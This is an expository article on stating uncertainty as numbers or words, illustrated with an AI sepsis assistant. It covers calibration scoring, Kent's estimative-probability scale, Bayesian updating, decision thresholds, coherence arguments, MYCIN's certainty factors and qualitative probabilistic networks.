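# Numeric and verbal uncertainty in AI decision-making

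## What it means to state uncertainty in numbers or in words

A person or a machine can express uncertainty in numbers, such as a probability or a range of probabilities, or in words, such as "likely", "low risk" or "I'm not certain". US intelligence analysts were arguing over which to use in the 1950s, and doctors and climate scientists debate it too. The choice now also matters for AI systems, especially large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce either form on request for people who then act on it.

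Suppose an AI assistant in a hospital reviews a patient's record for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. The assistant could tell the clinician on duty that the patient has "a 12% chance of sepsis" or that sepsis is "unlikely".

The clinician can compare a patient at 12% with another at 4%, or with the decision threshold, the level of risk above which acting is better on average than not acting. The hospital can also check the figure against events, since about twelve of every hundred patients given it should turn out to have sepsis. But the clinician can't tell from the figure alone what period it covers, which definition of sepsis it uses, or whether it came from a full set of blood tests or only a temperature and a pulse. The period matters because 12% within four hours is more urgent than 12% within a day, and *Progress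 in sepsis prediction models* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual window for early-warning models as 4 to 24 hours. The definition matters because the current one depends on a "suspected infection", for which, according to the same paper, doctors have no objective and uniform standard.

In conversation, listeners take a round figure such as 50 as approximate and a figure such as 52 as exact, according to the research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025). So a risk stated as "12%" suggests an estimate worked out to the nearest percentage point, whether or not it was.

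"Unlikely" also leaves out the time window and the definition, as well as the size of the risk. The clinician learns that the risk is below 50%, probably well below, but can't tell whether it is 30% or 3%, and that difference could decide whether the patient gets a blood test. However, the word doesn't imply a calculation that never took place. Ulmer and colleagues consider this vagueness an advantage on topics where no precise probability is available.

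### The range of forms

Between and beyond these two messages lie several others.

| Form | The sepsis message | What the clinician gets |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | "12%" | One value |
| Interval | "between 5% and 20%" | A lowest and a highest value |
| Ranking | "less likely than a drug reaction" | An order, with no distances |
| Category label | "low risk" | A band, whose edges may be invisible |
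| Hedge | "probably not sepsis" | A direction and a rough strength |
| Stated reasons for doubt | "the lactate result isn't back yet" | What is missing, with no degree attached |

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, draw up a longer list of nine, in order of falling precision. It starts with a full probability distribution, which spreads probability over every value a quantity could take, and runs down through ranges, predefined categories and loose verbal qualifiers to a bare admission that one could be wrong, then silence on the matter, then flat denial that any doubt exists.

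A system can combine forms. Reasons for doubt are useful alongside almost any other form because they show what would settle the question. For example, a clinician who is told that the lactate result is missing can ask the laboratory for it, but a hedge alone doesn't show the clinician what to follow up.

### Words that hide numbers, and numbers that are text

A statement of uncertainty is verbal if it uses words instead of digits, and qualitative if its content has no numerical size, though people often use the two terms as if they meant the same thing. A verbal statement can have a quantitative meaning. In an example from van der Bles and colleagues, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, calls something "likely", it means a probability of 66% to 100%. A qualitative statement can also be written without words, as when a mathematician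 writes a ranking entirely in symbols, with no numbers.

A verbal risk label can mislead because it depends on both a number and a cut-off that somebody chose. Suppose the sepsis software computes a 12% risk for a patient and prints "low risk" for anything under 15%. Lowering the cut-off to 10% would remove that label without any change in the patient.

*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a language model with intensive-care specialists at predicting a loss of blood flow to the brain that can follow a burst aneurysm. The model used a more cautious cut-off for "low" risk than the clinicians did, so it gave that label less often, both to patients who went on to suffer the condition and to patients who stayed well. Its fewer "low" labels among patients who suffered the condition are therefore not evidence of better judgment.

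Numbers can also mislead. A chatbot that writes "80% confident" generates that figure in the same way as the rest of its answer. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe how the model writes its reasoning, then its answer, and then a confidence figure based on everything it has written so far. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, infer that a language model has learned how people talk about confidence and not how often they turn out to be right. Theirs is a position paper, mostly by company authors, that argues for a different class of model, and the inference goes too far. Generated text can still track the truth if training rewards it for doing so, and Wang and colleagues study methods that add such a reward. But a stated percentage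 is not reliable just because it is a number, so someone has to check it against how often the model is right.

Verbal hedges deserve no more trust than numbers by default. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a phrase like "I am not very sure" may reflect a writing style the model has learned rather than what it knows.

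A stated percentage also differs from token-probability confidence, which someone with access to a model's internal workings can compute from the probabilities the model assigned to the pieces of text in its answer. The model never writes that number itself. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) measured both kinds of confidence, the models' hedges, and how often a model gave the same answer over repeated attempts, and treated the four as separate signals.

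### Credence, and how to score it

A probability in a message is supposed to express a credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Probability can also mean a frequency, the share of cases in which an event happens when the same situation recurs, but this reading is hard to apply to a single patient, who either has sepsis or doesn't. It is hard to say whether a language model has beliefs in any serious sense, but scoring its probabilities requires only the figures and a record of what turned out to be true.

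Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right: claims made at 80% are right 80% of the time. Suppose an assistant answers ten questions, writes "80% confident" each time, and gets six right. Its calibration gap is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to answers with differing confidence. It sorts them into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap in each group and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size:

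$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. A lower ECE is better. All ten answers fall into one group, so the ECE is 0.20.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability of each answer and its outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. If the assistant states 80% for ten answers and gets six right, each right answer adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the total and each wrong one adds 0.8² = 0.64, so the score is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28. Had it stated 60% each time, it would have scored (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24, the lowest score possible with a single figure for all ten answers. The difference of 0.04 between the two scores is the square of the calibration gap, 0.8 − 0.6.

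Ten answers are very few, though. An assistant that really is right 80% of the time would still get six or fewer out of ten right about one time in eight, so this one may just have been unlucky.

An assistant that is right 60% of the time and writes 60% on every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Wang and colleagues make the general point that constant confidence equal to overall accuracy gives perfect calibration and identical scores for right and wrong answers. Such scores lack discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

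Here are four ways the assistant could have labelled the same ten answers.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all ten | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 99% and 98% on those same two groups | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.71 |

Labelling the two groups 99% and 98% makes the probabilities wrong but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. A clinician needs discrimination to decide which of two patients to see first, and calibration to decide whether a probability of 12% is high enough to justify antibiotics.

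Some medical systems are poorly calibrated. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports relatively poor calibration in an updated version of a sepsis model. The model also raised many false alarms, and no more than half of the patients it flagged had sepsis at any cut-off. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* tested language models on records of sepsis, gastric cancer and acute leukemia. Their raw probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, which led to very high Brier scores. After a mathematical correction remapped the probabilities, the scores matched those of the best uncorrected conventional models. Much of the error therefore came from the probabilities the language models assigned rather than from how they ranked patients.

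### How likely, and on what evidence

Two assistants can both write "12%" for a patient even though their estimates differ in evidence quality, meaning how much good information lies behind a probability. One may have used three days of blood tests and hourly vital signs, and the other only the patient's age and temperature. One new blood result could easily move the poorly supported estimate to 40% or 2%, but would probably move the well-supported one less. A clinician therefore has reason to order a test before acting on the poorly supported estimate, and perhaps not before acting on the other, but cannot tell which is which from the number alone.

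van der Bles and colleagues call doubt about the fact itself "direct" uncertainty and doubt about the underlying evidence "indirect" uncertainty. Several fields report the two separately. In medicine, a system called GRADE rates the evidence behind a claimed treatment effect from very low to high quality. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets standards for intelligence analysts, and ODNI's *ICD 203* asks them to explain both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for the judgment. IPCC authors, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), have a qualitative confidence scale for the amount of evidence and the agreement among experts.

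Readers sometimes confuse likelihood with confidence. "Low confidence that the patient has sepsis" could mean a low probability or thin evidence. The US National Intelligence University describes senior officials who were confused by assessments that put likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. Cancer classification has a similar problem. The International Agency for Research on Cancer places processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because the evidence against each is equally suggestive. This does not mean they are equally dangerous, but van der Bles and colleagues report considerable public confusion over the scale.

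### Chance in the world and ignorance about it

A probability also does not show where the uncertainty comes from. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that before a fair coin is flipped, no extra context or training data would let a language model predict the result with better than 50% accuracy. This uncertainty comes from chance and is called aleatory. If the coin has landed but is covered by a hand, the probability of heads is still 50%, but the uncertainty now comes only from ignorance, and lifting the hand would remove it. This is called epistemic uncertainty.

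The sepsis figure can express either kind of uncertainty, or a mixture. If 12% is the probability that the patient has sepsis now, the uncertainty comes from ignorance, and tests can reduce it. If it is the probability that the patient will develop sepsis by tomorrow, some uncertainty may remain after any test available today, and it becomes more sensible to monitor the patient than to keep testing. Van der Bles and colleagues list an online calculator's statement that a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke "is 12.3%" under "no mention of uncertainty". The statement gives the probability of a future event but expresses no doubt about the 12.3% itself.

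The analyst partly decides where to draw the line between chance and ignorance. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls this a modelling choice, because a finer analysis might explain what another treats as random variation. The paper also describes uncertainty about the frame itself, meaning doubt about whether the variables, categories and type of model are adequate. A dispute over what counts as sepsis is one example. A percentage computed within one definition can't include the chance that the definition is wrong.

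### Kent's odds table

Sherman Kent sat on the board that produced the US government's National Intelligence Estimates. In March 1951 one of these estimates called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". According to Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), a State Department official asked a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent replied that they were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

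Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to tie phrases to numbers. They began with eleven phrases but dropped that scheme because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the odds and defined five bands: "almost certain" for 93%, give or take about 6; "probable" for 75%, give or take 12; "chances about even" for 50%, give or take 10; "probably not" for 30%, give or take 10; and "almost certainly not" for 7%, give or take 5. They reserved "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate, and they allowed it no modifiers, which ruled out "serious possibility".

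Kent treated "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not" and glossed it as about one chance in four. By this table, the two sepsis messages don't mean the same thing. A 12% chance is too low for "unlikely" and is at the top of the range for "almost certainly not", a phrase that few clinicians would want for a one-in-eight risk of organ failure. Kent also noticed that "improbable" makes a 30% chance of something important sound negligible, when it is in fact highly significant.

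Kent called the scheme's supporters "mathematicians" and its opponents "poets", a label he meant as mild disapproval. The poets thought that writing about speculative matters could convey only a general sense, and one of them accused Kent of trying to give language "a bogus precision". Their best argument was that many readers are poets too and don't notice when a word like "probable" has been carefully chosen. Kent accepted this but deplored it. The CIA acknowledged in its later introduction to the essay that the effort to quantify such judgments "did not prevail". However, ODNI now requires analysts who express likelihood to choose from fixed sets of terms, one of which runs from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

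## What exact probabilities let a system calculate

A system can use an exact probability, such as the patient's 12% chance of sepsis, directly in three calculations before it acts. It can revise the probability when new evidence comes in, compare it with a decision threshold, and multiply it by other probabilities to estimate how likely a chain of events is.

### Updating on a test result

Suppose the hospital has a rapid blood test for sepsis. It comes back positive for 80% of patients who have sepsis (its sensitivity) and negative for 90% of patients who don't (its specificity). Among 1,000 patients like this one, 120 have sepsis, and 96 of those test positive. The other 880 don't have it, but 88 of them also test positive. So of the 184 patients who test positive, 96 have sepsis, or about 52%. A negative result would lower the probability to about 3%.

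The rule behind this calculation is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest to write in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the test result is among patients with sepsis than among patients without it:

$$\text{new odds} = \frac{0.12}{0.88} \times \frac{0.80}{0.10} \approx 0.136 \times 8 \approx 1.09$$

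Odds of 1.09 to 1 are a probability of about 52%.

Suppose a second test with the same error rates is also positive. If the two tests err independently, meaning that an error on one doesn't make an error on the other more likely, the odds rise eightfold again and the probability reaches 90%. But if the laboratory ran the same contaminated sample twice, the second result adds no information and the probability stays at 52%. The formula can't determine which case applies, so someone has to know how the tests work.

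An assistant that starts from "unlikely" has to choose a number before it can update. "Unlikely" covers 10% to 40% on NATO's official scale, which *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared with other formats. One positive test would raise 10% to 47% and 40% to 84%. If the assistant passes on only the word, the original 12% also can't be recovered. Vandeventer and colleagues prove in general that no later model, however large, can recover from a description what the description left out.

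### Deciding whether to treat

Suppose that missing a case of sepsis costs 9 units of harm and treating a patient who doesn't have it costs 1. (Setting these costs is partly a moral judgment.) If $p$ is the probability of sepsis, leaving the patient untreated has an expected cost of $9p$. Treating has an expected cost of $1 - p$, because the harm of needless treatment arises only if the patient doesn't have sepsis. Treatment is better on average when $9p > 1 - p$, so the decision threshold is:

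$$p^* = \frac{\text{cost of needless treatment}}{\text{cost of needless treatment} + \text{cost of a missed case}} = \frac{1}{1 + 9} = 10\%$$

At a probability of 12%, treating has an expected loss of 0.88 and not treating has an expected loss of 1.08, so the clinician should treat. An estimate three percentage points lower would reverse that decision.

"Unlikely" could fall on either side of the threshold. A clinician will treat if they take it to mean 25%, as Kent did, but not if they take it to mean 5%. An official scale resolves this only for some thresholds. Every value in NATO's range for "unlikely" is at or above 10%, so here the word is enough to decide on treatment. But if a missed case carried a loss of 4 units instead of 9, the threshold would be 20%, which is inside the range, and the clinician would need a more exact probability to decide.

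The system can also use these figures to calculate the value of the blood test. Treating all 1,000 patients gives a loss of 880 units, and treating none gives a loss of 1,080. If the hospital tests everyone and treats only those who test positive, it misses 24 cases and treats 88 people needlessly, for a total loss of 24 × 9 + 88 = 304 units. The test therefore reduces the loss by 576 units per 1,000 patients compared with treating everyone, if waiting for the result does no harm.

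### Chaining several steps

A patient with sepsis benefits from the assistant only if several things go right. Suppose the assistant has an 80% chance of flagging the case, the clinician has a 90% chance of acting on the flag in time, and the first antibiotic has a 70% chance of working. The chance that all three happen is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 50%, which is lower than any of the individual chances.

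The multiplication is exact if each figure is conditional on the earlier steps having gone right, so that 90% is the chance of prompt action on the cases the assistant flags. If the figures are overall averages, multiplying them assumes that the steps are independent. They may not be, since a patient with unusual symptoms is probably both harder to flag and easier for a busy clinician to dismiss. Without that assumption, the three averages imply only that the answer is between 40% and 70%.

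It is even harder to see how fast a chain weakens when the probabilities are given in words. NATO's "likely" covers 60% to 90%, so a plan that depends on three independent "likely" steps could have anywhere from a 22% to a 73% chance of success.

### How people do this arithmetic

People who read a system's output often have to combine several estimates without help. In *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments, with 213, 201, 26 and 343 participants, who averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities. Participants given exact values such as .75 were more accurate and more consistent than those given words such as "likely". This held for both intelligence analysts and non-experts, and after the researchers accounted for calculator use.

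In the fourth experiment, numerical ranges such as ".70 to .80" had no advantage over words. Exact values helped partly because people who received them were more likely to calculate in their heads and less likely to guess. Ranges may not help because people don't know what to do with them. A program, however, can multiply .70 to .80 by itself and get .49 to .64.

When two advisers agree, people also combine their forecasts differently depending on whether the forecasts are numbers or words. *Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2022) found in eight studies with 7,334 participants that people tend to average numerical forecasts, so two forecasts of 60% lead them to estimate 60%. They are more inclined to treat verbal forecasts as adding up, so two forecasts of "likely" can lead them to conclude "very likely".

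Averaging two advisers' probabilities is sensible if they looked at the same evidence, because their agreement adds little. If they looked at separate evidence, agreement should push the estimate further towards certainty. For example, two independent forecasts of 70% on a question that started out even combine to about 84%. *Combining Forecasts From Advisors* (Strueder and Windschitl, 2024) tested whether people notice the difference. Participants judged a tennis pair's chances after hearing from two scouts, who had either both watched both players or watched one player each. Participants moved further towards certainty when the scouts had separate evidence, about equally with words and with numbers, but words still led to more extreme estimates overall. Using numbers therefore prevents some drift towards certainty, but people who average them by habit can end up too cautious.

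### Arguments that belief should be numerical and coherent

These calculations are useful only if the credences they use are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. One such rule is that the credences in a statement and in its negation must add up to 1. There are three well-known arguments that a rational agent's credences must be coherent, and one of them is also meant to show that a rational agent must have numerical credences at all.

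The Dutch book argument uses betting losses to argue that credences should follow the rules of probability. It comes from a passing remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, philosophers still dispute what he meant it to show. Suppose a clinician has a credence of 0.20 that a patient has sepsis and 0.90 that the patient doesn't. If credences are fair prices, the clinician will pay 20 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the patient has sepsis, and 90 cents for a bet that pays $1 if not. Exactly one bet will pay out, so the clinician spends $1.10 to receive $1. A set of bets like this, which loses money whatever happens, is called a "Dutch book". Credences are open to a Dutch book if and only if they break the rules of probability.

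*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) sets out the two premises about prices. An agent with credence $p$ ought to pay $pS$ for a bet that pays $S$, and an agent who ought to pay certain prices for two bets separately ought to pay their sum for both together. Critics reject each premise, because a cautious person may reasonably pay less than a bet's expected value, and may not want a second bet at the same price after buying the first. The first premise also assumes a single fair price. Somebody could buy the sepsis bet at up to 5 cents, sell it at 20 cents or more and refuse to trade in between. With suitable prices on other bets, this person avoids every sure loss without having an exact credence.

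The accuracy argument leaves money out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* credits the original version to James Joyce, who proved in 1998 that, for a certain class of inaccuracy measures, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate in every possible state of the world. The clinician's credences of 0.20 and 0.90 show how this works. If accuracy is measured by squared error, as in the Brier score, then credences of 0.15 and 0.85 do better whether or not the patient has sepsis:

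| Credences in sepsis and no sepsis | Total squared error if sepsis | Total squared error if no sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.90 | 1.450 | 0.050 |
| 0.15 and 0.85 | 1.445 | 0.045 |

Critics object to measuring inaccuracy by squared distance from the truth. With plain distance instead, 0.15 and 0.85 only tie with the incoherent pair, and no coherent pair beats it in both cases. Defenders reply that the measure should be strictly proper, meaning that an agent with coherent credences always expects its own credences to score better than any others. Squared error is strictly proper, unlike plain distance. That seems a good reason to prefer squared error, but requiring a strictly proper measure is a further assumption about what accuracy is. Since the theorem compares one set of numbers with another, it also can't show that an agent without exact numbers ought to acquire them.

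In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage tried to derive exact probabilities from an agent's preferences between acts, where an act is anything that has a definite result in each possible state of the world. The agent must be able to rank any two acts or be indifferent between them (completeness), and the ranking must not be circular. If two acts have the same result in some states, that shared result must not affect the choice between them. Savage's representation theorem shows that an agent whose preferences meet these and some more technical conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility with exactly one probability function.

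A choice between two bets could put a number on a clinician's credence that a patient has sepsis. One bet wins a prize if the patient has sepsis, and the other wins the same prize if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is red. If the clinician is indifferent between the bets when 12 of the balls are red, the credence in sepsis is 0.12.

But the clinician might have no preference at 8 red balls, or at 12, or at 20. Critics reject completeness more often than any other condition, and in 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann called it perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. A standard way to tell indifference from an inability to compare is to make one option slightly better. If the clinician is indifferent between the sepsis bet and a draw from the urn, adding one red ball should make the clinician prefer the urn. If it doesn't, the clinician can't compare the two.

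Defenders of completeness argue that a system must either raise an alert or stay silent, so it will rank its options in practice. They add that an agent with gaps in its preferences can swap a good option for one it can't compare with the first, then swap that for a slightly worse version of the original, and end up worse off. Critics answer that a forced choice can be arbitrary, and that the agent can avoid the loss by remembering what it has already turned down. The critics have the stronger argument, at least on what the theorem proves. It shows what follows from complete preferences, and a clinician who lacks them isn't obviously irrational. Without completeness, the theorem's argument naturally leads to a set of probability functions instead of one.

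### MYCIN's certainty factors

A system that attaches numbers to its beliefs also needs a sound way to combine them. MYCIN, an early medical AI system, lacked one. Researchers at Stanford built it in the 1970s to diagnose and treat meningitis and blood infections. It was an expert system, a program that reasons with if-then rules collected from specialists. Its developers first tried probabilities. Heckerman recounts in *The Certainty-Factor Model* that the usual way to apply Bayes' theorem at the time assumed that all pieces of evidence were independent given each disease, which was often false. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan therefore invented the certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 attached to each rule.

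A certainty factor represents a change in belief, not a probability. MYCIN combined two pieces of evidence for the same conclusion by adding their factors and subtracting the product, so 0.5 and 0.9 gave 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95. It multiplied the factors along a chain of rules.

Adams's *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* showed that certainty factors could rank diagnoses in the wrong order. If evidence raises the probability of one diagnosis from 80% to 90% and another from 20% to 80%, the first has a certainty factor of 0.5 and the second 0.75, so the less probable diagnosis scores higher.

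*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, by MYCIN's developers, describes further faults in the program's certainty factors. When several rules supported a hypothesis, their combined factor rose quickly towards 1, and ten rules at 0.3 each were enough to reach 0.97. The original version totalled the evidence for and against a hypothesis separately, then subtracted the total against from the total for. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the total in favour to 0.999, but a single contrary rule at 0.8 then cut the result to 0.199. MYCIN treated any conclusion below 0.2 as unknown, so it sometimes reached wrong conclusions. The developers changed the formula in about 1977, after which the same evidence gave 0.99.

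The factors also mixed the probability of an infection with the harm of missing it. *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that often kills and resists most common antibiotics, got extra weight so that the program would not overlook it. That may have been good medicine, but nobody could properly compare such a factor with a decision threshold, because the harm of missing the infection would count in both.

MYCIN still performed well. The factors in its rules originally had 1,000 steps between 0 and 1. In 1979 two members of the project, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, rounded the factors to much coarser scales and reran ten meningitis cases.

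| Steps between 0 and 1 | Cases with the same list of organisms | Cases with the same treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 5 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 4 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

A scale with five steps is about as coarse as a short list of probability words, and using it changed no treatment in the ten cases tested, though that is a small sample. The developers attributed this result to features of the task. Chains of rules were short, often only one rule supported a conclusion, and one drug could cover many organisms. They accepted that the model might fail where a program had to pick a single best diagnosis.

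### How Bayesian networks replaced them

In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), Heckerman showed that MYCIN's rules for combining certainty factors contradicted their original definition. He then redefined the factor through the likelihood ratio, $\lambda$, as $(\lambda - 1)/\lambda$ for favourable evidence. The blood test for sepsis has a ratio of 8 and so a factor of 0.875. MYCIN's rule combines two positive tests into a factor of about 0.984. Bayes' theorem gives the same result for two independent tests, because their ratios multiply to 64, which corresponds to a factor of $63/64$. MYCIN's rule was therefore Bayes' theorem with a built-in independence assumption, the kind of assumption its inventors had wanted to avoid. With more than two possible diagnoses, the assumption was even stronger than the one they had rejected.

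When the assumption fails, the rule counts evidence twice. Heckerman gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands died after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. If the reports all come from one source, they should carry much less weight than reports from separate sources, but certainty factors give them the same weight in both cases.

In a second example, two neighbours phone Mr. Holmes to report that his burglar alarm is ringing, and the rules give burglary a certainty factor of 0.94. Then Holmes hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. This should make a burglary less likely, since the earthquake already explains the alarm. But the rules count the earthquake as evidence for the alarm and the alarm as evidence for burglary, so the factor for burglary rises to about 0.99.

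A Bayesian network, also called a belief network, handles this correctly. It is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and a table giving the probability of each event for every combination of its direct causes. A missing arrow is an explicit claim of independence. With Heckerman's probabilities for the Holmes case, the probability of a burglary starts at 0.01%, rises to 0.16% after the two phone calls and falls to 0.06% after the earthquake report. If nobody had phoned, the report would have left it at 0.01%. The certainty factor of 0.94 was roughly right as a measure of change, since the calls multiply the odds by about 16, but it was far too high as a probability of burglary.

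The network needs 12 probabilities for its six events, where a full table of every combination would need 63. That is still more than one number per rule, which is why some of MYCIN's developers had preferred the simpler scheme. Shortliffe later came to support belief networks, and in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman call them a promising approach to building expert systems. Heckerman notes that people find it much easier to judge which events are independent than to estimate probabilities, so an expert building a network draws the arrows first and adds the probabilities afterwards.

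## Representing uncertainty without exact probabilities

A Bayesian network needs an exact probability for every entry in its tables, and a clinician may have no sound way to supply them all. Several other formal systems need only a ranking, a direction of influence, a coarse grade of belief or a range of numbers, depending on the system.

### Comparative probability

A clinician who can't estimate the probability of sepsis as a number may still be sure that sepsis is less likely than a drug reaction. Comparative probability derives further comparisons from judgments like this. The philosopher Patrick Suppes argued that people can realistically make such comparisons directly, but not numerical judgments. Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, add that comparisons seem more reliable and more stable over time than point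 estimates.

In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed rules that a ranking of events should obey:

- An impossible event is no more likely than any other event, and it is less likely than a certain one.
- Of any two events, one is at least as likely as the other.
- If A is at least as likely as B, and B is at least as likely as C, then A is at least as likely as C.
- Adding the same outcome to both sides of a comparison doesn't change it, as long as neither side already contained that outcome.

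The last rule corresponds to adding numeric probabilities. If sepsis is less likely than a drug reaction, then "sepsis or a virus" is less likely than "a drug reaction or a virus", as long as the patient has only one of the three.

Any set of probabilities produces a ranking that obeys these rules. De Finetti conjectured that the reverse also holds, so that some set of probabilities fits every ranking that obeys them. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed that this is false. Their counterexample, as van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, present it, has five outcomes, which could be five diagnoses of which exactly one is correct:

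| Less likely | More likely |
|---|---|
| c | a or b |
| b or d | a or c |
| a or e | b or c |
| a, b or c | d or e |

A complete ranking can contain all four comparisons and still obey de Finetti's rules. If the outcomes had probabilities, both columns would add up to 2a + 2b + 2c + d + e. But each entry on the left must be smaller than its partner on the right, so the left total would also have to be smaller than the right total. The totals can't be both equal and unequal, so no probabilities fit this ranking.

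The logician Dana Scott stated the missing condition in its standard form in 1964. It concerns two lists of events in which each outcome appears as many times in the first list as in the second. If each event on the first list is at most as likely as its partner on the second, then each event must be exactly as likely as its partner. This condition rules out the example above. A ranking that meets it along with the basic rules always fits some set of probabilities.

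However, the condition has to hold for lists of every length, so it is an infinite series of conditions. Ibeling and colleagues prove that no finite list of axioms can replace the series under the ordinary rules of inference. If people may also add probabilities explicitly, a short list of axioms is enough, and checking a set of statements for consistency gets no harder. They suggest that the ban on addition may therefore be artificial.

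Ranking explanations by likelihood often isn't enough to decide on treatment. If a fever has three possible explanations, and sepsis is less likely than a drug reaction, which is less likely than a virus, the probability of sepsis could be anything from zero to just under a third. Comparing sepsis with an event whose probability equals the treatment threshold would help more. If the threshold is 10%, a clinician who judges sepsis more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn with 10 red balls in 100 can decide to treat without estimating an exact probability.

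Learning from a test is harder to represent, because it depends on how likely sepsis is given a positive result, and a plain ranking doesn't contain such conditional comparisons. Adding them brings back a lot of arithmetic, even when no statement contains a number. For example, suppose that "A and B" is exactly as likely as not, and that A given B is exactly as likely as B. Together, these statements force the probability of B to be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71%. Checking whether a set of statements is consistent also becomes harder, as far as computer scientists know.

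De Finetti's second rule, like completeness in Savage's theorem, is questionable because a person may be unable to rank two events. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that practical judgment cannot give a numerical value to the probability of every argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on imprecise belief. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) studies when an incomplete ranking fits some set of probabilities. Usually it fits many such sets, which together could represent the person's state of belief.

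### Qualitative probabilistic networks

In 1990 the computer scientist Michael Wellman introduced a version of the Bayesian network that keeps the arrows and replaces the tables with signs. A plus on the arrow from A to B means A never makes B less likely, whatever the state of B's other direct causes. A minus means A never makes B more likely, a zero means A has no effect, and a question mark means the effect is unknown or changes with circumstances. The burglar-alarm network in the previous section has 12 probabilities. A qualitative version would need five signs for its arrows and a few more for how causes interact, and a specialist could probably supply them in minutes.

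The system multiplies signs along a path, so a minus followed by a plus gives a minus. When two paths lead to the same event, it adds their signs. Two pluses give a plus, but a plus and a minus give a question mark, because the network doesn't record which effect is larger.

*Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* (Renooij and van der Gaag, 2013) illustrates the problem with a small fictitious network about antibiotics and diarrhoea. Antibiotics can cure typhoid fever, which causes diarrhoea, but they can also cause diarrhoea by disturbing the patient's bacterial flora.

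| Path from antibiotics to diarrhoea | Signs along the path | Combined sign |
|---|---|---|
| Through typhoid fever | − then + | − |
| Through bacterial flora | + then + | + |
| Both paths together | − added to + | ? |

The question mark accurately reflects the uncertainty, but it is little use to a doctor who has to decide whether to prescribe. Any later conclusion that depends on it alone is also a question mark.

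To remedy this, Renooij and van der Gaag divide influences into strong and weak ones at a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.30, the effect of antibiotics on typhoid is strong, because they change its probability by 0.34. The effect of typhoid on diarrhoea is also strong, but both influences on the other path are weak. Two strong influences in a row change the probability of diarrhoea by at least 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and two weak ones change it by at most 0.09, so overall antibiotics don't make diarrhoea more likely. The method can't settle every conflict, because two strong influences in a row might change a probability by only 0.09, while a single weak one could change it by as much as 0.30.

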